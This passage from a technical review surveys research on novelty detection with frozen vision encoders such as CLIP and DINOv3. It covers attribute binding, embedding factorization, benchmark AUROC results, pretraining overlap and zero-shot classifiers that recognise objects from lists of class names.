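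The gap was still 10 points when Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other items onto real ImageNet photographs, though the correlation was weaker, at 0.75. An image generator might draw odd pairs less clearly, which could explain part of the gap on generated images. That gap shrank only slightly with model size, from 14.8 points in the smallest model to 13.4 in the largest. Further training on pasted images reduced the gap to 1 point on new images of that kind but made little difference on the generated ones, so CLIP had not learned to handle unusual pairings in general.

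The two results are compatible because Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right image was in the top ten, whereas Qu and Xie required the top label to be correct. CLIP can usually recognize familiar objects in a new combination, but less reliably than in a common one. This weakness could help novelty detection if unusual combinations lower an object's logit, because max logit would then be sensitive to them. Neither team tested this, and a wrong label may have a high logit.

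### Which attribute belongs to which object

A photograph of a red cube and a blue sphere contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue cube and a red sphere. To tell them apart, an encoder has to represent which attribute belongs to which object, which is called binding. An encoder that doesn't do this can give both scenes the same representation, as can happen with a person on a cat and a cat on a person.

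In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP could match photographs to the correct caption rather than one with words swapped, where guessing would be right half the time. CLIP was right 62 per cent of the time when attributes were swapped, as in calling a cat open and a door crouched. When the objects in a relation were swapped, such as grass eating a horse, it scored 56 per cent for spatial relations and 61 per cent for verbs. Two other image-text models scored 87 and 88 per cent on attributes.

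Yuksekgonul and colleagues traced the problem to CLIP's training, which rewards it for matching images with their captions. Knowing which things are in a picture is usually enough to find the right caption. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed this by shuffling the words in captions and, separately, by cutting images into as many as nine pieces and rearranging them. Most models still matched images and captions nearly as well as before. The retrieval results of Wiedemer and colleagues are therefore also weaker evidence about combinations, because a model could do well on that task while ignoring arrangement.

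However, a caption test cannot show where the information gets lost. The image embedding might lack it, or might contain it in a form that doesn't line up with the text embedding. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, separated the two possibilities by training linear probes on the image embeddings alone. For each kind of object, such as cubes, they trained a probe to predict that object's colour or texture in scenes with two objects. They tested the probes only on scenes whose combinations of objects and attributes were absent from the probes' training data.

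| Images | CLIP choosing between two captions | Probe on CLIP's image embedding | Captions after a linear correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR (simple solids) | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals, attributes tied to position) | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes independent of position) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The last row is the most important. In PUG:SPAR, the animal on the left is always blue or covered in grass, and the one on the right is always red or made of stone, so a probe can use position as a shortcut. Koishigarina and colleagues created PUG:SPARE to remove that shortcut, and the probe was still 95 per cent accurate.

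A fairer baseline for these scores is much higher than the one the paper uses, 0.12, which is the rate for guessing among eight colours. If an encoder recorded only which colours were present, and not which object had which, a probe could pick one of the two colours in a PUG:SPARE scene and be right half the time, because the two animals always differ in colour. In CLEVR, the objects share a colour in one scene out of eight, which raises the expected score to 0.56. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained an encoder to list a scene's colours without linking them to objects, and probes on its embeddings scored 0.66 on CLEVR. CLIP's 0.96 is well above both figures.

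The linear correction in the last column multiplies each text embedding by a matrix learned from correct and swapped captions. It leaves the image embeddings unchanged, so they must already have contained the binding information. On real photographs, the correction raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.69 for attributes and from 0.63 to 0.82 for relations.

The caption tests therefore show that CLIP is unreliable at matching arrangements with text, but not that its image encoder gives different arrangements the same embedding. At least for two objects, the image embedding usually distinguishes them. Detectors that use only image embeddings, such as those based on nearest-neighbour distance, may avoid a failure that affects caption-based detectors.

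The information becomes harder to recover in crowded scenes. The image probes' accuracy fell from about 0.9 to about 0.6 as the number of CLEVR objects increased from two towards ten. Part of that drop may come from the scoring, since a scene with three cubes counted as correct only if the probe got all three colours right. In another test, Koishigarina and colleagues filled scenes with green spheres and red cubes and trained a probe to tell whether there was also a single red sphere. The probe was right more than 80 per cent of the time with up to 35 objects, while CLIP's caption matching was at chance.

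That search resembles detecting a novel combination, because the odd object has a familiar colour and a familiar shape. But the probe, unlike a novelty detector, had hundreds of labelled examples of what to look for.

### Why perfect factorization would cause aliasing

CLIP appears to represent a scene roughly as the sum of its objects. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contained it, then predicted the embedding of each two-object scene by adding the two objects' vectors. On PUG:SPARE, these sums explained 75 per cent of the variation in CLIP's embeddings and 78 per cent in DINOv2's, compared with 47 per cent for a random encoder. Using separate vectors for different positions raised the figures for CLIP and DINOv2 to 84 and 86 per cent. Subtracting one object's vector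 from a scene's embedding and adding another's produced an embedding that probes usually classified as the edited scene.

Now suppose that each object's vector were itself an exact sum, with one part for colour and one for shape. A red cube with a blue sphere would have the embedding

u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere)

and a blue cube with a red sphere would have exactly the same one. An encoder that adds up its objects therefore cannot also factorize each object perfectly without aliasing these two scenes.

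What separates them is whatever the factorization leaves out. If e is the part of an object's vector that the colour and shape vectors don't explain, then

u(red cube) = u(red) + u(cube) + e(red, cube)

and the difference between the two scenes is

e(red, cube) + e(blue, sphere) − e(blue, cube) − e(red, sphere)

These leftover terms contain all the information about which colour goes with which shape. Binding therefore requires some departure from perfect factorization, even though an R² well below 1 is a shortcoming when the task is to name the parts of a single object.

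The leftover can follow a simple rule. Suppose the first number in an object's vector is 1 for red and −1 for blue, the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere, and the third is the product of the first two. In a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere, the vectors (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) add up to (0, 0, 2). In a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere, they add up to (0, 0, −2). The first two numbers cancel in both scenes, so only the third distinguishes them. The rule works just as well for a combination that never appeared in training.

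Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh found this kind of multiplication in models they trained from scratch on enough combinations, and those models could bind the parts of unseen objects. CLIP's leftovers did not follow such a rule. A small neural network given an object's colour and shape could not reliably predict the object's vector, and the researchers concluded that CLIP had more or less memorized each combination separately.

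The irregular part left over in an embedding may still distinguish a new arrangement from others, but no rule guarantees that the difference will be large. Two arrangements might have embeddings that are far apart, while two others that look equally different to a human have nearly identical ones.

### Newer encoders and the loss from summarizing

Most of the vision transformers in these studies divide an image into small patches and give each patch its own list of numbers. They also produce a summary vector for the whole image, which simple detectors often use as the embedding. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much each contains about which objects are present, as opposed to which features. They defined the binding information in a representation Z as

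I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where O records which objects are in the scene, H(O) is the uncertainty about O beforehand, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known.

In scenes with several objects, the summary vector contained less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch vectors contained almost all of it. Huang and colleagues estimated the remaining uncertainty from the errors of trained probes, so a better probe might find more binding information in the summary vector. Even so, the large difference suggests that some aliasing happens when the model condenses the patch vectors into one. A detector that used the patch vectors might then recognize an arrangement that a detector using the summary vector would miss.

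The type of probe also matters. Huang and colleagues found that the binding information in the summary was mostly quadratic, meaning that a probe has to multiply pairs of numbers to read it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested DINOv3 with a linear probe, which recovered the geometric properties of a cartoon face almost perfectly when it was the only face in the image. With two faces, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every property, and the probe could not reliably tell which properties belonged to which face. The embedding may still have contained that information in a form that a linear probe could not read, such as a quadratic one.

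Strong encoders represent objects as units at the patch level, at least in part. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches belonged to the same object. Always answering "no" would have been right 72.6 per cent of the time. The probes reached 90.2 per cent with the large version of DINOv2 and 82.9 per cent with CLIP, but only 76.3 per cent with MAE, a model that learns by filling in missing parts of images. The giant version of DINOv2, although bigger than the large one, scored slightly lower, at 88.8 per cent.

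Singal (2026) found in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that this signal weakens with distance. For large objects in DINOv3, the probe's average probability that two patches belonged together fell from 0.74 for nearby patches to 0.50 for the most distant ones. CLIP showed a similar decline in a smaller check. The probe recognized 97.5 per cent of same-object pairs for the smallest objects, but 61.6 per cent for the largest. A patch-based detector might therefore treat an unfamiliar object that fills much of the image as several loosely related pieces, each of which could be familiar.

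The signal also depends partly on category. Probes on DINOv2 and DINOv3 were 12 to 14 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The gap remained when Singal compared patches at similar distances and objects of similar size, and it was about twice as large as patch similarity alone would produce. If the same is true of objects that merely resemble each other, an encoder would be most likely to blend a new object with its neighbours when they look similar to it, as with an unfamiliar vehicle in a line of ordinary cars.

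## Novelty-detection benchmarks with frozen pretrained encoders

Novelty-detection benchmarks test whether a detector can use the information in an embedding, which the binding studies measured. A researcher runs images of known classes through a frozen encoder and fits a detector to their embeddings. The detector then scores new images from both known and novel classes. Unlike a probe, it is fitted without examples of the novel classes. A high AUROC therefore supports both of Dietterich's claims for the novel classes tested, that their embeddings differ from those of known objects and that a detector can pick up the difference with a standard score.

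Many papers also report FPR95, the measure that Li and colleagues used. It is the share of novel images accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of known images. A lower FPR95 is better, and it can be poor even when the AUROC looks respectable.

### The case for fine-tuning

In 2021, the best results on near novelty came from encoders fine-tuned on the known classes. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took a vision transformer pretrained on the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-100. They then used Mahalanobis distance, with a separate average for each class, to detect images from CIFAR-10. Their best AUROC was 0.96, up from a previous record of about 0.85. They also scored 0.96 when they did a version of the task themselves.

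To illustrate why they thought fine-tuning was needed, they plot embeddings of two known classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one novel class, automobiles. The pretrained transformer already placed the three classes in separate clusters, but the detector, which used Mahalanobis distance, did not single out the automobiles until after fine-tuning.

A few examples of the novel classes closed most of the remaining gap. Fort and colleagues reached 0.987 with one labelled image per novel class, but nobody can collect labelled images of an unforeseen object in advance.

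### Two detectors without labels

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, asked whether newer encoders still need this help. They mainly used DINOv3, which learned from about 1.7 billion images without labels. They kept the encoder frozen and gave the detectors known images without their class names.

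Their first detector uses the simplest form of Mahalanobis distance, with one average and one covariance matrix for all known images. They add 0.0001 to the variance in every direction, which serves the same purpose as the arbitrary floor in the elephant example.

The second detector, ReSCOPED, examines the local shape of the distribution. It uses a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, trained on the embeddings of known images. From this model, ReSCOPED estimates

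s(z) = ∇ log p(z)

which is the direction in which known embeddings become denser fastest, and how steeply. It also estimates the curvature κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z)), or how quickly that slope changes, and combines the two:

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

The detector flags an image if its value of T is rare among known images.

If the known images form a bell-shaped cloud in d dimensions, centred at zero with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, then s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. When d is large, nearly all points lie about √d from the centre, where T is about 1. At the centre, T = 0. Mahalanobis distance rates a point there as the most familiar possible, but ReSCOPED flags it because almost no known images lie there. This difference could matter in practice, since Dietterich and Guyer found most novel images in the middle of their map.

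Barkley and colleagues tested three sizes of DINOv3: small (S), base (B) and large (L). For the CIFAR tests, they shrank all images to the same low resolution and then enlarged them, so that differences in sharpness could not reveal which images were novel. For the harder tests, they used 200 ImageNet classes as known and took the novel images from two sets in OpenOOD, a standard suite of benchmarks. SSB-hard contains classes that Vaze and colleagues selected as close relatives of ImageNet classes, and NINCO contains images that its creators checked individually for known objects.

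| Known / novel | Detector | DINOv3-S | DINOv3-B | DINOv3-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ReSCOPED | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.969 |
| ImageNet-200 / SSB-hard | Mahalanobis | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 / SSB-hard | ReSCOPED | 0.617 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| ImageNet-200 / NINCO | Mahalanobis | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
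| ImageNet-200 / NINCO | ReSCOPED | 0.612 | 0.838 | 0.910 |

These are large gains. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for the stream insects, the large model's Mahalanobis results correspond to equal error rates of about 9 per cent on CIFAR-100, 17 per cent on NINCO and 22 per cent on SSB-hard. The SSB-hard rate is still slightly worse than the 20 per cent that Dietterich considered unusable.

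Fine-tuning also looks less necessary than it did in 2021. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, ReSCOPED scored 0.943 on the frozen large model, compared with 0.96 for Fort and colleagues' best fine-tuned model.

ReSCOPED's performance appears to come mostly from the encoder. SCOPED, an earlier detector, computes the same kind of statistic from images instead of embeddings, and it scored 0.477 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, no better than guessing. ReSCOPED scored 0.969 on embeddings from the large DINOv3. The plotted scores also show that novel images lie farther from the centre of the known ones when the encoder is larger.

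The average gap between the two detectors on the ImageNet-200 tests also shrank, from 0.093 with the small model to 0.037 with the base model and 0.005 with the large one. Mahalanobis distance did better with the small model, and ReSCOPED did better with the base model. Barkley and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models and concluded that the choice of detector matters less as representations improve.

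The comparison across sizes is weaker evidence for broad training, however, because all three models learned from the same image collection and differ only in what a larger model can do with it. Comparing generations of DINO at the base size roughly shows the effect of more data, although the training methods changed too. Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 scored 0.895 with the first DINO, 0.952 with DINOv2 and 0.923 with DINOv3. The score fell between DINOv2 and DINOv3 even though the training data grew twelvefold from DINOv2's 142 million images. For photographs of house numbers, a far novelty, the score rose from 0.829 with DINOv2 to 0.990 with DINOv3.

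### Have distance methods recovered?

Dietterich and Guyer found Mahalanobis distance nearly useless on small classifiers. The new scores are much better, but the tests differ in almost every respect. The old encoders were trained only on labelled images of the known classes. The old CIFAR-10 test also took its novel classes from CIFAR-10, while the new one takes them from CIFAR-100. The old ImageNet tests had 1,000 known classes instead of 200.

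*Fi-ImageNet-1k* allows a fairer comparison because it tests different encoders on the same known classes and the same novel images. It consists of 655 mislabelled photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. Two annotators independently examined each candidate, using reverse image searches and a language model's description, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. Known and novel images come from the same collection, so a detector cannot separate them by differences between sources. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) warns that detectors can exploit such hidden differences in other test sets.

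The table gives AUROCs for three detectors. Both DINO models are frozen and have a linear classifier on top, while the other encoders were trained on ImageNet labels.

| Encoder | Max logit | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 0.718 | 0.615 | 0.742 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.786 | 0.814 | 0.811 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 0.715 | 0.812 | 0.827 |
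| EVA02-L | 0.720 | 0.833 | 0.842 |
| DINOv2-g, frozen | 0.773 | 0.744 | 0.754 |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | 0.794 | 0.708 | 0.806 |

Mahalanobis distance performs much worse than max logit with ResNet-50, as it did for Dietterich and Guyer, but it outperforms max logit with the three encoders also trained on ImageNet-21k. The earlier failure was therefore not inherent in distance methods. However, Mahalanobis distance again performs worse with both frozen DINO models, including one more than twenty times the size of the largest that Barkley and colleagues tested.

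The last row also limits their conclusion about detectors, because it shows that a larger encoder does not make every reasonable detector equivalent. On the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3, plain Mahalanobis distance missed 93.0 per cent of the novel images and relative Mahalanobis++ missed 64.4 per cent. The two detectors that performed similarly on DINOv3-L may have done so partly because the novel images were easier.

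Relative Mahalanobis++ makes two changes to the plain method. Mahalanobis++, which Maximilian Müller and Matthias Hein introduced in 2025, rescales every embedding to length 1 before fitting the averages and covariance. The relative version subtracts a second distance:

R(z) = minₖ Mₖ(z)² − M₀(z)²

Here Mₖ is the distance to the average of class k, and M₀ is the distance to the average of all known images. Barkley and colleagues use essentially M₀ alone as their score. On DINOv3-7B, subtracting M₀ raised the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.800 even without rescaling. For novel objects that closely resemble a known class, M₀ presumably depends more on how unusual the photograph is than on what it shows.

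Rescaling helps because an embedding's length can be misleading. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, explain that a classifier can keep reducing its cross-entropy loss by lengthening embeddings it already classifies correctly. When they rescaled the embeddings of a classifier trained on ImageNet, nearest-neighbour detection improved from 0.678 to 0.720. Classifier training cannot be the whole explanation, because Mahalanobis++ also improved on the plain method with DINOv3-7B, which learned without class labels (0.763 against 0.708). Mahalanobis++ made almost no difference with DINOv2-g.

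Distance methods also give different results from each other. *In or Out?* (2023), the paper that introduced NINCO, reports that for one vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance let an average of 22.4 per cent of novel images pass on cleaned versions of other benchmarks, while nearest-neighbour distance let 48.2 per cent pass. Both used the same encoder, so the difference must come from the detectors.

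### Objects that resemble known classes

Near novelty remains the main difficulty. With the best of 21 detectors chosen for each of its eight supervised or linearly probed models, the lowest pass rate on *Fi-ImageNet-1k* was 64.4 per cent. The same procedure gave pass rates as low as 16.9 per cent on NINCO. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* is hard by design, because it consists of images that ImageNet's labellers had mislabelled. It is a good test of lookalikes but probably a poor guide to how often a system will fail on novel objects in general.

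Older benchmarks are difficult partly because some of their images contain known objects. The NINCO paper sampled 400 images from each of eleven test sets and removed those that contained a known ImageNet object, which left only 208 of the 400 from SSB-hard. For EVA02-L, the average pass rate across the eleven sets was 22.6 per cent on the full versions and 12.2 per cent on the cleaned samples. On SSB-hard, it fell from 33.1 to 24.0 per cent, so contamination accounts for some of the model's errors there but not most.

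*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) examines features inside vision transformers and suggests why lookalikes are hard to detect. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each embedding had 768 numbers and the set had 7,680 features, of which at most 128 could be active for any image. Each ImageNet class had its own characteristic group of features, with little overlap between most classes.

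Novel images activated the features of the class they were mistaken for, but more weakly than real members of that class. For instance, novel plants that the classifier called plant pots activated many plant-pot features and almost no rosehip features. Their activity was also spread more evenly, without the few very strong features typical of a real plant pot. Oh and colleagues turned this difference into a novelty score. They take the most important features of the predicted class, rescale their activations to add up to one, and compute

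D = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

where Pᵢ is feature i's share of the activity in the new image and Qᵢ is its share in the average image of that class. The score is zero when the two patterns match. Because of the rescaling, it responds to the pattern of activity and ignores its overall strength.

This fits the familiarity hypothesis, with novel objects appearing as weak versions of known ones. But the autoencoder was trained only on ImageNet's training images, so it was unlikely to develop a feature for anything those images lack. If an embedding contained a direction specific to a new object, the autoencoder would probably leave it out of its reconstruction. Comparing the original embedding with the reconstruction could reveal such a direction. The study is therefore better evidence about how novel objects resemble known ones than about whether they also differ in some other way.

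The new score detected far novelty well but was much less reliable on close relatives of the known classes. With a ViT-B encoder, its AUROC was 0.952 on iNaturalist plants, 0.857 on NINCO and 0.722 on SSB-hard. On SSB-hard, Mahalanobis++ reached 0.740 and max logit 0.642. Switching to DINOv2 raised the new score's AUROC to 0.768, but 80 per cent of the novel images were still accepted as familiar.

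*Fi-ImageNet-1k* provides some evidence that the embeddings contain more information than these detectors use. Image-text models reject most of its images when given the correct names of the novel objects, which a deployed detector would not have.

Fine-tuning also helps in specialized settings. Cappio Borlino and colleagues took several datasets of textures, aerial photographs, scenes, car models and everyday objects, and split the classes of each into known and novel halves, so both halves came from the same source. Nearest-neighbour detection with DINOv2 averaged 0.798 with the frozen encoder and 0.886 after fine-tuning. This supports the view of Fort and colleagues more than the CIFAR results do.

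Fine-tuning did not help on every test. With ImageNet as the known set and far novelties from other collections, the frozen DINOv2 scored 0.925, and the best detector on the fine-tuned version scored 0.904. Cappio Borlino and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can pull novel images closer to the known classes, because it adapts the features to those classes alone. Averaging the weights of the frozen and fine-tuned models kept the benefit within datasets, with a score of 0.891.

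### Were the novel classes new to the encoder?

The main objection to these benchmarks is that their "novel" classes may be new to the task but not to the encoder. Most are ordinary animals, plants and household items, and DINOv3 probably saw many of them in training. Barkley and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

Overlap of this kind has complicated other results. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that a small subset of CLIP's training data contains images similar to those in some robustness tests, and suggests that this explains part of CLIP's apparent robustness. That analysis did not cover novelty detection, where the effect of overlap is less obvious. Training on images of a novel class could help an encoder separate that class from the known ones, but it could also make those images look more normal.

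Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* They trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 on top of encoders pretrained on ImageNet. The novel images came either from ImageNet classes, which were covered in the encoders' pretraining, or from sources Miyai and colleagues considered unfamiliar to the encoders, such as CIFAR-100. The second and third columns below use the classifier's top probability as the score.

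| Encoder and pretraining | CIFAR-100 (less familiar) | ImageNet classes (familiar) | ImageNet classes, nearest-neighbour distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 0.883 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2, no labels | 0.848 | 0.694 | 1.000 |
| ViT-S, with labels | 0.907 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| ViT-S, DINO, no labels | 0.861 | 0.800 | 1.000 |

Familiar classes were easier to detect when the encoder had learned from labels and harder when it had not. Miyai and colleagues think that training with labels packs each class into a tight cluster that falls outside the regions of the known classes, while training without labels leaves a class's images more scattered, so some land inside those regions. They support this explanation with a drawing, not with measurements of the clusters.

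The perfect nearest-neighbour scores may partly reflect image quality. CIFAR images are tiny and blur when enlarged, whereas the ImageNet photographs are sharp, so a detector could separate them without recognizing any object. CIFAR-100 also contains many kinds of object that ImageNet covers, which weakens the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar classes. When Miyai and colleagues used the sharper photographs of Caltech-101 as the known set, nearest-neighbour distance still scored between 0.962 and 0.986, so image quality is unlikely to explain all of its success.

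The study shows that overlap between the pretraining data and the novel classes does not necessarily inflate a result, especially for encoders like DINO that learn without labels, but it doesn't show how the encoders would perform if those classes had been absent from pretraining.

Testing this requires removing the classes from the pretraining data and training again. *OpenPatch* (2023) reports such an experiment with 3D objects. Its detector uses a pretrained network to compare parts of a new object with parts of known ones. The researchers removed every class identical or related to the known and test classes, then repeated the pretraining. Detection became only slightly worse, and they attribute most of the decline to the smaller training set. This is the most direct evidence on the objection, but it concerns 3D shapes and a much smaller network than DINOv3.

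Garrepalli's oracle results are less reassuring. The oracle did clearly better on CIFAR-10, but only slightly better on CIFAR-100, when the encoder had also been trained on the novel classes. That training used labels, so the effect might be smaller for DINO, which is trained without labels.

Labels may also have affected the results on SSB-hard, whose novel classes come from ImageNet-21k. The table shows pass rates from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* for the best of the 21 detectors in each case.

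| Encoder | ImageNet-21k labels in training? | NINCO | SSB-hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SwinV2-B | Yes | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Yes | 26.3% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B | Yes | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| EVA02-L | Yes | 16.9% | 33.1% |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | No | 18.1% | 51.4% |

DINOv3-7B does clearly better than the three base-sized models on NINCO but slightly worse on SSB-hard. This may be because the other models had already learned SSB-hard's "novel" classes by name. The models differ in too many ways to be sure, but the pattern is a reason to distrust SSB-hard scores for any encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21k. It also complicates the finding in *In or Out?* that pretraining on ImageNet-21k produced the best detectors.

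Overlap alone cannot explain why detection improves from DINOv3-S to DINOv3-L, since all three sizes share a training collection. But a larger model might retain more information about rare classes, so the improvement could still depend on overlap.

A convincing test would train two large encoders on the same number of images, one with the novel classes and their close relatives and one without them. It would be easier to test an existing encoder on photographs of products that went on sale after its training data were collected. Until someone runs such a test at scale, the DINOv3 results are good evidence about novelty to the task but only suggestive about novelty to the encoder. The small experiment with 80 extra CIFAR-100 classes remains useful because it did exclude the novel classes.

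### Classes and combinations

All of these benchmarks define novelty by class. None withholds a combination of familiar objects or attributes and tests whether the detector flags it.

One of these benchmarks even penalises detectors for flagging new combinations of object and style. In part of it, Cappio Borlino and colleagues fit the detector to objects in some visual styles, such as photographs and paintings, and test it in another, such as clip art. A known object in the new style is a combination that the detector has not seen, but the benchmark counts it as known. The frozen DINOv2 scored 0.713 with nearest-neighbour distance when the known images covered five styles and the test used a sixth. Some of the errors may therefore be cases where the detector correctly noticed something new.

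Detectors that work well on unseen classes may still miss unseen combinations. Mahalanobis distance with a single average works well on DINOv3-L, but in the n-by-n example it barely detected an unseen combination under slight noise, even though the encoder represented the combination perfectly. Researchers could check whether this happens with real encoders by using the image sets from the factorization studies. PUG and MPI3D label every combination, so researchers would only need to fit the detectors to frozen embeddings of some combinations and score the rest.

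## Tests of models that recognise objects from a list of names

Most of the detectors in these benchmarks need example images of the known classes, but CLIP and similar models can work from the classes' names alone. Someone writes a list of names, such as "cat" and "dog", and a text encoder turns each name into a vector in the same space as the image embeddings. The model then gives the image the name whose vector is closest in direction to the image's embedding. Adding a class only requires adding its name to the list. Although these models have trained on much of the web, they can still encounter novel categories because they can answer only with names on the list.

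### An elephant on a list of cats and dogs

The model measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It then turns the similarities into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(100 cos(z, tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(100 cos(z, tⱼ))

Here z is the image embedding, tₖ is the vector for name k, and 100 is roughly the multiplier that CLIP uses.

Suppose each embedding has four numbers and a length of 1. The vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for "cat" is (0, 1, 0, 0), so an image's first two numbers are its similarities to the two names. Photographs of dogs also have a large third number, and photographs of elephants have a large fourth number.

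| Image | Embedding | Probability of "dog" | Similarity to a stored dog photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear dog | (0.28, 0.22, 0.93, 0) | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| Blurred dog | (0.21, 0.19, 0.96, 0) | 88.1% | 1.00 |
| Elephant | (0.20, 0.15, 0, 0.97) | 99.3% | 0.08 |

The elephant's embedding is almost at right angles to those of the dogs, so nearest-neighbour distance would flag it easily. But the model gives a higher probability to the elephant being a dog than to the blurred dog being one. The fourth number has no effect on either similarity, and the probabilities depend only on the gap between the similarities, which is 0.05 for the elephant and 0.02 for the blurred dog. If we add "elephant" to the list, with a vector whose similarity to the image is 0.29, the model gives that name a probability above 99.9 per cent.

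A wrong name can come from the list, the matching of image to text, or the encoder. If adding the correct name to the list fixes the error, the list caused it. If the correct name is already on the list and the model still picks another, but a probe on the image embedding can identify the object, the error lies in the matching, as when CLIP mixed up which colour belonged to which shape. There is reason to suspect the encoder only if the probe fails too.

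### Taking the right name away

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested six classifiers of this kind, including CLIP and SigLIP. They had the models classify each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed, so every answer in the second run was wrong. They then checked whether the models were less confident in these answers than in their correct answers from the first run.

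The models were less confident in their wrong answers, but not by enough to separate them reliably from the correct ones. With the highest probability as the score, the AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.84. A threshold that kept 95 per cent of the correct answers also kept roughly 62 to 71 per cent of the wrong ones, judging by the paper's precision figures. Making 95 per cent of the accepted answers correct would have required discarding about nine tenths or more of the correct answers.

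Both runs use the same photograph, so the image embedding is identical. If a model named the object correctly in the first run, its encoder and matching were good enough to pick that name out of 1,000, and the error in the second run came from the list. The experiment is therefore good evidence that broad training does not make a list-based classifier reject unlisted objects, but it provides no evidence of aliasing. No detector could pass this test from the image embedding alone, because the "known" and "novel" versions of each image have the same embedding.

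The test is probably somewhat too harsh. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the images for 625 ImageNet classes and found that 38 per cent of the images showed objects from more than one class. When Miller and colleagues removed one name from the list, the model may sometimes have correctly named something else in the picture. ImageNet also has near-duplicate classes such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", so removing one can leave a correct answer on the list.

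### Adding names for everything else

Miller and colleagues also tried adding entries to the list of names to catch unlisted objects. These entries were either random strings such as "braxl" or random vectors with the same average and spread as the vectors for the real names. An image counted as unknown if it matched one of these entries best. The table shows how many of the 50,000 wrong answers remained, with accuracy on the ordinary test in brackets.

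| Classifier | No additions | 2,500 random words | 2,500 random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 50,000 (62.1%) | 35,092 (57.3%) | 40,497 (58.6%) |
| CoCa | 50,000 (63.4%) | 34,360 (58.2%) | 49,866 (63.4%) |
| ImageBind | 50,000 (76.8%) | 22,872 (68.4%) | 33,349 (71.9%) |
| SigLIP | 50,000 (75.7%) | 26,110 (69.0%) | 2,258 (21.1%) |
| LanguageBind | 50,000 (78.5%) | 21,230 (69.1%) | 49,032 (78.4%) |

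Adding random words to the list removed more than half of ImageBind's errors but lowered its accuracy by about eight points. With CLIP, the words mostly caught errors that already had low confidence, which a threshold could have removed anyway. Adding random vectors barely helped CoCa and LanguageBind, and it made SigLIP reject nearly everything, including most of the objects it should have named. Some additions worked far better than others, such as the string "awy" with ImageBind, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why.

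Listing every noun in the dictionary is not a solution either. Adding real nouns related to ImageNet's classes to the list worsened both accuracy and the detection of unlisted objects.

A more selective method, NegLabel, picks nouns from the WordNet dictionary that are unlike the known names. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested it and six other detectors on 17 sets of known classes. When ImageNet was the known set, the share of novel images accepted as known was 13.1 percentage points lower with NegLabel than with the highest probability alone. The share was 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on handwritten digits. NegLabel chose nearly the same nouns each time, and nouns that suit photographs of everyday objects help little with digits.

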